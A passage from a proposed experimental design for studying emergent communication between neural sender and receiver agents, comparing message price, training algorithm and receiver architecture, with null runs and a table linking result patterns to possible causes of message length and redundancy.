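1. The price is either zero or 0.1 per symbol. A receiver that has to guess the missing digits has an error of ln 16, or about 2.8, while the longest possible messages cost only 2. Even the most long-winded perfect code therefore does better than silence.
2. The training algorithm is either Gumbel-Softmax or the hybrid method. The receiver learns by ordinary backpropagation in both, so the comparison is cleaner than one with REINFORCE.
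3. The receiver is either an LSTM or a transformer.

This makes eight versions. Each is run from 100 random starts, making 800 runs in all. Every run uses the same batch size, layer sizes, scoring and bonus for unpredictable choices. With 100 runs, a success rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with 25 for four runs. Every run continues for the same number of updates, because stopping as soon as the agents succeed would leave them no time to simplify their code.

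The researchers would record these measurements throughout training, for failed runs as well as successful ones:

- the share of the 256 numbers that the receiver gets right
- the average message length
- the surplus information, H(M) − H(M | K), where M is the message and K the four digits the receiver sees
- the causal influence of messages on the receiver's answer, with K held fixed

Surplus is more useful than total entropy because it also makes sense for failed runs. A successful code always has an H(M | K) of 4 bits. Suppose a failed pair has an H(M) of 5 bits and an H(M | K) of 3. Its total entropy is only 1 bit above the minimum, so the code looks efficient, but its messages omit 1 bit the receiver needs and repeat 2 bits it already has.

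At the end of each run, the researchers would also remove the symbols that seem to make no difference and train a new receiver on the shortened messages. If the new receiver does as well as one trained on the full messages, the removed symbols were padding. A new receiver is needed because the old one might do worse on the shortened messages only because it was trained on the full ones.

Each version also needs 100 null runs, in which the program scores the receiver's guesses at the four missing digits against random digits, so nothing the sender writes can improve the score. Any change in the messages then comes from the training procedure, or from the penalty in the versions that have one. The null runs may exaggerate how much a code would drift after the agents have succeeded, because their errors persist and the updates stay large.

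Another 100 runs, with the hybrid method and a price of zero, would help separate two possible reasons for low surplus, self-reinforcement and the difficulty of coordination. A program would replace the learning receiver and use the sender's current probabilities to calculate the best answer to every message, so the sender would never have to wait for its partner to learn. If surplus still fell as much as it does with a learning receiver, the difficulty of coordination would not be the main reason.

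| Cause | Pattern of results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency pressure | At a price of zero, surplus falls well below its level in the null runs with both algorithms and both receivers, but falls much less when the receiver always knows the code |
| Channel cost | At a price of zero, messages stay long or keep their surplus. At 0.1, individual pairs shorten them in all four combinations of algorithm and receiver |
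| Drift | At a price of zero, length and surplus vary widely between random starts, much as in the null runs, with no consistent difference between algorithms or receivers |
| By-product | At a price of zero, one algorithm or receiver consistently produces longer messages or more surplus than the other, with equal success |

Message length and surplus may have different causes, so more than one pattern could appear. A penalty on length would also reduce surplus, because naming all 256 numbers takes longer messages than naming 16 groups. Low surplus is therefore evidence of efficiency pressure only in the runs without the penalty.

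Suppose, for illustration, that without a penalty on length, messages average 17 symbols with an LSTM receiver and 6 with a transformer, and that with the penalty they average 5 and 4. A study that used only LSTM receivers would report that the penalty removed 12 symbols. The full experiment would show that it removed only 2 with a transformer, so most of those 12 were due to the type of receiver. To call that extra length a by-product, the researchers would still have to show that it didn't help the agents learn, for instance by lowering the maximum message length and checking that as many pairs of agents succeeded.

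The same game could measure how much reward agents lose by using a readable code. The researchers would fix the sender so that it writes the four missing digits in order, using one symbol for 0 and another for 1. Each message would then take five symbols, including the marker, which is 2.375 more than the shortest code's average. With a penalty of 0.1 per symbol, the agents should lose about 0.24 compared with using the shortest code. With no penalty, they should lose nothing. But the fair comparison is with the codes that agents actually learn. If those averaged seven symbols, the readable code would earn more reward under the penalty, and efficiency could not explain why the agents' own codes were hard to read.
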